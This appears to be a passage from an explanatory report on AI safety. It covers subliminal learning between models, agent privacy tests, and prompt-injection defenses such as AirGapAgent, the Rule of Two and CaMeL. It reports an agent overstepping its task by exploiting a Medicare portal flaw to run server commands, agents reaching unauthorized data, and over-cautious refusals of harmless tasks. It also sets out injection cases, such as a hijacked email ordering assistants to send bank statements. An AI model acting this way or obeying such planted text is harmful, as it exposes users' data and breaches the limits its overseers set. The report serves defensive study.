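| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Even with weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. The lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with a much larger loss of that ability. Adding toxic text helped most when it made up about 10 percent of the training data.

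Li and colleagues explain this by entanglement. A model represents more concepts than it has separate directions for, so concepts share directions, and rare ones share the most. If u is the direction for toxicity and v is the direction for some harmless concept, each of length 1, then moving the model's activity k units away from toxicity also moves it k(u · v) units away from the harmless concept. Removing 5 units of toxicity therefore removes 4 units of the other concept if u · v is 0.8, but only 1.5 units if it is 0.3. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, entanglement fell as a rare pattern became more common. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal activity slightly better when the training data included 4chan.

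These models were small and trained on little text. The toxic text was added to a fixed amount of clean text, so the models trained on 4chan also had more training text overall. The approach also depends on someone applying the steering, and anyone who downloads such a model can leave it off and get the more toxic version.

*Alignment Pretraining* contains a similar result. After post-training, the model whose pretraining data included text about misbehaving AIs throughout chose the misaligned option 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

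### When to introduce safety data

That result depended on timing. When the researchers added the documents about misbehaving AIs only in a short final stage of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 43 percent of the time after post-training. The effects of bad examples may be easier to correct if a model trains on them early and then trains on plenty of other text. Good examples worked at either time. Adding them only in the final stage took about a tenth as many invented documents and led to the same 9 percent rate of misaligned choices after post-training.

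Sam, Goyal and colleagues studied timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting each model on text that a filter had classified as safe. They introduced harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests, at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all.

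With ordinary text generation, the models first given this material 20 or 60 percent of the way through training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Fine-tuning on harmless math problems can make a model less safe, and the model given the material from 20 percent onward resisted this best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn about safety better once it has learned the basics of language and the world.

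The best time was different for models that also learned to mark harmful text with a special tag. A search procedure can use the tag by writing several continuations at once and dropping those the model is most likely to tag. This worked best when the tags were included from the start of training, presumably because the model had longer to learn what they meant.

Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, but the amount alone can't explain the results, since the models trained on the most safety data were not always the safest. The study suggests that explaining harmful material works better than only removing it. It doesn't show that removing it is worse than doing nothing, because none of the four schedules used the original, unfiltered text.

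### Subliminal learning

Filtering out bad examples requires recognizing them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data in which neither people nor other models could detect it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl. Misaligned behavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way, which matters because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote.

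Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting points, and they proved a theorem about models that share one. A simplified version shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher learns a trait by changing its parameters by a small amount t. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on some unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers. The teacher's outputs on that task then shift by about Jt. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, that step is

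s = ηJᵀJt,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

t · s = η|Jt|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly toward the teacher whenever learning the trait has shifted the unrelated outputs at all. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different, so the overlap can be negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees this only for the student's first step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) checked the later steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student then learned only to match the teacher's spare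 outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognized 55 percent of real digits, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

The student's steps pointed toward better digit recognition 78 percent of the time, but only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### How robust is the effect?

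Later experiments show that a shared starting point makes a large difference but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small language models, varying what the two models shared. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student. Among these, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial parameters and were trained on their text in different orders, 19 percent of students passed this test, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

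Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when tested with the opening instruction used in its training, and in 1 percent when the instruction gave the model a different name. A developer who tests with only one prompt could easily miss the trait.

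Feng and colleagues reproduced part of this result. After training on lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3 percent of the time, and a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on did so 87 percent of the time. The effect is not unique to LoRA, since it also grew stronger with more data and with other limits on how much training could change the model. They argue that such limits favor simple solutions, and that a fondness for cats may be a simpler way to account for thousands of lists than many separate adjustments. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found transfer without LoRA when researchers gave the teacher its bias by steering instead of instruction.

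The same paper by Feng and colleagues describes a way to pass on a bias without generating any text. Researchers take an existing set of paired answers and keep the pairs in which an instruction, such as to love owls, most increases a model's preference for the better-rated answer. A student model trained on these pairs can pick up the bias. Developers already use language models to filter training data, so a biased filter could in principle pass on its bias through the documents it selects, even if each one is harmless.

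### Inferring a censored fact

A model can also infer a withheld fact from other facts in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave Paris a code name, "City 50337," and trained GPT-3.5 further, using only the city's distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometers away. Distances from a few known places are enough to locate a city. When asked what the code name stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could also answer questions about the city's food, which the new training data never mentioned.

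Other experiments hid a rule or a probability. In one, models trained on documents that each recorded a single coin flip could often tell whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling these apart reliably takes at least about 120 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents. They did so without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor would have no reasoning to read.

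The models struggled with more complicated rules, and the researchers thought the models were unlikely to be able to reconstruct anything dangerous. The researchers had also built each dataset around the hidden fact, whereas clues in ordinary training text are scattered among irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave both models, and current models are far more capable than either. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about what a model could infer today.

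### How far the comparison with proxies holds

Both routes resemble the redundant encoding that lets a credit model recover an applicant's sex. In each case, training rewards the model for recovering the missing information. Locating the city helps the language model predict distances. A preference for owls helps the student model predict the teacher's numbers, because a teacher with that preference was slightly more likely than a neutral one to produce them. Many weak clues can also together reveal the information, so deleting the most suspicious items may achieve little.

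The comparison fits the hidden city best. A postcode reveals something about a person's group because of where people live, much as distances reveal Paris because of its location. Anyone with the right background knowledge can make either inference. The main difference is that a credit model uses the inferred sex only to predict the label, while a language model can name the city and combine it with everything else it has learned.

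The comparison is much weaker for subliminal learning, because nothing in the world connects owls with particular numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the connection depends on meaning, as it might if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the altered model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a connection based on meaning, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The signal seems to depend largely on accidental connections that teacher and student share.

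An auditor can measure how well the other columns in a bank's data predict sex by training a classifier on them, as Ceccon and colleagues did. No comparable check would find a preference for owls in a list of numbers unless the auditor already suspected it or had the right model to test. Part of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of small models and 5 to 36 percent in another. An auditor who had lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the frequencies.

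The remedies differ too. Because transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, a developer can reduce the risk by checking which model wrote the training data and choosing a teacher from a different family. This is less reliable when the data are ordinary sentences. Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which a preference passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday requests, and people who read the answers closely could often find faint traces of the preference. Using a different teacher would not hide the city, because the distances to Paris would be the same.

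## Do limits on context and tools make AI agents safer?

Limits on context and tools are meant to control what an agent reads while it works, which filtering the model's training data doesn't do. Developers use these limits mainly to keep an agent from sharing private information with the wrong people and from obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in what it reads.

### When an agent has a reason to use a fact

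Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to work out from a diagram whether the best possible agent would respond to a given fact. Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

race → high school → education → grade

high school → predicted grade ← gender

The university trains the model to predict later grades using each applicant's high school and gender but not their race. In this imagined case, race affects which high school people attend, and gender has no effect on grades.

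To find out what an optimal model responds to, we delete the arrows from any inputs that don't help it. We delete the arrow from gender, because gender provides no information about the grade, and keep the arrow from high school. A path still leads from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race. Under such an incentive, every optimal model would change some of its predictions if applicants' race were different. If no path had remained, at least one optimal model would have ignored race.

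Withholding race therefore isn't enough. The university also has to withhold the high school, which removes the path but leaves the model with nothing useful to predict from.

The test follows only causal links, so it can miss a proxy. Suppose the withheld fact is religion, and the model sees an applicant's first language, which helps predict grades. Family origin influences both religion and first language, but neither causes the other. The diagram would show no response incentive on religion, yet the predictions could still differ between religious groups. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their method requires knowing the causal relationships and can't compare the strength of different incentives.

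A related quantity, the value of information, matters more for agents. It is

(best expected reward with the fact) − (best expected reward without it).

When the grade model has the high school as an input, race adds nothing to its predictions. If the university withholds the school, race would improve them. The grade model can't search for the missing information, but an agent with tools can.

Suppose an agent gets one point for each correct report. Its reports are correct 60 percent of the time with public figures and 90 percent of the time with a restricted file, so using the file adds an average of 0.3 points per report. The file would add nothing if a permitted source were just as good. Closing off that source can therefore give the agent more reason to try the file. The file stays private only if the agent can't reach it or expects to lose more than 0.3 points by trying.

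### Who receives a fact, and for what

Whether an agent may pass on a piece of information depends on the context, so no fixed list of secrets can specify what it may share. A patient's medication belongs in a message to her doctor but not in a restaurant booking. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, the setting, and terms such as confidentiality. A change in any one of these can be enough to make the flow inappropriate.

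Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) turned this theory into a test in *AirGapAgent*. They invented 20 users, described each with 26 facts, and chose eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering questions at a job interview. A language model judged which facts were appropriate to share for each task, and the researchers checked its judgments. Six facts, including ethnicity and social security number, were inappropriate for every task, and no fact was appropriate for all eight. Some judgments were debatable, such as the model's approval of sharing vacation preferences at a job interview because an employer may need to schedule shifts.

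### Giving an agent only what the task needs

An agent ordinarily receives all of its user's information and an instruction to share only what is appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues attacked such agents by having the party they were talking to invent a situation in which sharing would seem appropriate. In one example, a restaurant asks for the user's age and claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the agent answers truthfully.

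Their alternative, AirGapAgent, divides the work between two language models. The first is given the task and the user's data but not the other party's messages, and it selects the facts needed for the task. The second exchanges messages with the other party and has only those facts. The story about aliens can still fool the second model, but that model has much less data to reveal.

The table shows results for 20 of the facts and six of the tasks, where the right answer was clearer.

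| Model | Private facts protected under attack: all data | Private facts protected under attack: selected data | Appropriate facts shared, no attack: all data | Appropriate facts shared, no attack: selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

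These models are old, and a current one might reject the story about aliens. But the protection doesn't depend on the second model detecting the lie, so the design should still help against more convincing lies.

The agent could sometimes guess a withheld fact from the others. For example, a full name in an email address suggests the person's gender and perhaps their ethnicity. In a harder test with open-ended questions, the first model withheld gender in 73 percent of the cases where it was private, and the second in only 39 percent. The scoring counted any answer other than a refusal as a failure, even a wrong guess, so the true rate of disclosure was probably lower. The multiple-choice scores in the table understate disclosure, because they count a withheld fact as protected even if the agent guessed it.

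The first model also needs an exact description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as health care, the share of private facts it withheld fell from 90 to 57 percent.

### Tests on real websites

Bagdasarian and colleagues gave their agents neat lists of facts, but a real assistant must handle long conversations that mix relevant and irrelevant details. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate. In one task, an agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code and mentioned the absence, even though nobody was trying to trick it.

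GPT-4o avoided revealing irrelevant private facts in 63.8 percent of tasks. When its instructions explained what counted as sensitive and gave examples of careful reasoning, that share rose to 91.5 percent, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 45.5 to 41.5 percent. The same instructions improved privacy for all six models and lowered their completion rates by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points. Many of the new failures were refusals to do harmless things, such as commenting on a post.

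The privacy scores can be misleading because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to reveal anything. Before the extra instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best privacy score, 90.2 percent, but completed only 35 percent of the tasks.

Models' answers to questions about privacy also predicted their behavior poorly. GPT-4o scored 91.5 percent when the researchers asked it whether sharing the private facts would be acceptable, but 63.8 percent when acting. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that such questions often overstate how careful models are. But their comparison appears to use task completion rates instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from their main results, Llama 3.3 70B did better when acting (88.2 percent) than when questioned (81.7 percent).

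These instructions left all the data in the agent's context. The researchers also tried having GPT-4o remove unnecessary data before the agent started, much as AirGapAgent does, but found the results unsatisfactory. This is probably because selecting items from a list is easier than cutting the right sentences out of a conversation.

### Permitted data and reachable data

AirGapAgent's second model could only answer questions, so it had no way to retrieve facts it lacked. A web agent with access to its user's accounts may be able to find them. *GapLeak* (2026) describes agents that didn't have enough permitted data for their task and turned to more sensitive sources, which they could reach but weren't authorized to use. Misleading guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected.

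We would expect this from the value of information, since the permitted data left a gap that the sensitive sources could fill. Telling agents to use only the access they needed reduced the disclosures but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. A rule about which data an agent may use is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a tool that cannot retrieve forbidden data.

### Prompt injection

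In a prompt injection, an agent treats text it is reading as an instruction to follow. A web page about hotels might contain an instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to email the user's travel documents to a certain address. The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the page as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but this doesn't guarantee that it always will.

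Some defenses are meant to limit the damage when an injection succeeds. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. How much this helps depends on how narrowly each permission is defined. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes an agent confined to a sandbox, a closed environment with a short list of permitted actions. If sending email is one of them, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in an ordinary-looking message.

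Meta's "Agents Rule of Two," published in October 2025, concerns combinations of access. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It reads content that an outsider could have written.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal data through an injection generally needs an agent that reads untrusted input, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. One rule requires a person or some other reliable check to approve the agent's actions if a task needs all three properties. The rule is easy to apply, but two properties are enough for some kinds of harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in public might post something libelous even if it has no access to private data.

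### How CaMeL separates plans from content

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent combine all three kinds of access but controls how data move between them. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

The planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Another model reads the untrusted emails or web pages and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a date or an address. It has no tools and can't send instructions to the planning model. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.

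Separating the models protects the choice of steps, but an attacker could still change the data that a legitimate step uses. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could block sending a document to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

The protection comes from the program around the models, so it holds even if the reading model treats everything an attacker writes as true. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They report that it completed 77 percent with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defense.

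These guarantees depend on the quality of the policies and the interpreter, and someone has to write a policy for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where a plan will send data. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to check plans before they run.

### An email assistant under attack

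Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to find the latest email from her plumber and forward the invoice to her accountant. A criminal has taken over the plumber's account and added a line to the email telling AI assistants to search the mailbox for bank statements and send them to another address. If Maria's assistant has full access and obeys the line, it will send the statements.

With narrow enough permissions, the attack fails even if the assistant obeys. It can read only the plumber's messages and write only to the accountant, so it can't find any statements or send anything to the criminal. But if the mail service offers just two permissions, one to read the whole mailbox and one to send messages, the assistant needs both for this task, and least privilege doesn't stop the attack.

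Under the Rule of Two, the assistant is not allowed to finish the task alone, because it reads outsiders' emails, has access to a private mailbox and can send messages. It could write a draft for Maria to send. She would probably notice a strange address if she checked the draft.

CaMeL writes the plan before it reads the email. The plan is to take the invoice from the plumber's latest message, look up the accountant's address in Maria's address book and send the invoice there, and the criminal's line can't add a step to it. If Maria had asked the assistant to send the invoice to whatever address the email gave, the criminal could have chosen the recipient. But CaMeL would label that address as coming from the email, and a policy could block the message or require Maria's approval.

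None of these defenses would help if the criminal had changed only the bank account number on the invoice. The right document would go to the right person, and the accountant would pay the criminal. CaMeL also has trouble with a request such as "do what the plumber asks," because the planner would need to read the untrusted email to plan the steps.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Limits on access should also help when an agent causes harm without any attacker involved. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to use the internet to research public spending on medicine.

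According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent that breached Australia's Medicare site was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get nonpublic data from another Australian health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare site that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

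OpenAI documented the breach in August, during a review of past agent runs, and told the Australian government in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." His government plans to create an AI safety regulator.

Withholding passwords from the agent would have made no difference, because exploiting the flaw didn't require one. The Rule of Two would have allowed the agent, since it read untrusted websites and could communicate with them but started with no private data. CaMeL protects a planner from other people's text, but nobody seems to have planted an instruction here, and the agent apparently went too far in pursuing its task.

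A list of approved websites probably wouldn't have stopped the agent, because a list for research on Australian medical spending would probably have included the Medicare portal. A tool that supplied only saved copies of public pages would have worked better, because the agent could not have sent commands to the live server. But researchers often need to run new queries on a statistics site, which saved copies don't allow. A developer could allow live access only to sites whose owners have agreed to it, or let the tool send only certain kinds of query.

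The attempt at the other agency failed because that agency's defenses protected its data, but the agent still had a reason to look for the information elsewhere.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's initial account, summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the attack began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, and later used a third engineer's computer to take the money.

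Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told the newspaper that the attackers had reached two more engineers' computers partly by using one of Binance's internal AI tools on October 20. The other steps, which included reusing stolen credentials and exploiting an overly broad permission to deploy software, were conventional and needed no AI.

Segal does not explain what the AI tool could access, so we can't tell how much limiting its access would have helped. If it could reach engineers' computers or credentials that its normal work didn't require, least privilege might have blocked that route. But the attackers had been working on the theft for months and might have found another. Narrower deployment permissions could have mattered more, but that would mean applying least privilege to people and ordinary software rather than to the AI tool.

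Defenses against prompt injection may not have helped. CaMeL, one such defense, trusts the user's request, so an attacker who controls an engineer's computer can make the request themselves. To limit the damage, a company has to restrict what the tool can do for real engineers too.

Narrower access could have blocked the fake-interview attack more directly. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't access the real one's files. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected to the affected engineers.

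### What narrow access costs

An agent with less access completes fewer tasks, although the loss was often modest in these experiments. Some failures matter more than others. An assistant that can't see its user's favorite films gives worse recommendations, but one that books a restaurant without knowing about the user's peanut allergy could put them in danger.

Many systems ask the user when they lack access to something they need. AirGapAgent can do this when, for example, a doctor needs a fact that the original task didn't mention. But an attacker's question can reach the user in the same way, with a believable story attached, and the user may be no better than the model at recognizing the lie.

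Frequent requests also make careful checking unlikely. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 comes from an attack. The user will see an attack about once every 100 days, and someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.95 percent of the time. Reading each request for ten seconds would take more than five hours for every attack that appears. Approval is therefore more useful when the system rarely asks for it. A system like CaMeL can help by asking only when an untrusted source has determined something important, such as who will receive a document.

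Missing context can also make an agent easier to deceive. If Maria's assistant could read her plumber's earlier invoices, it might notice that the bank account number had changed. An assistant that can read only the latest email has no earlier number to compare.
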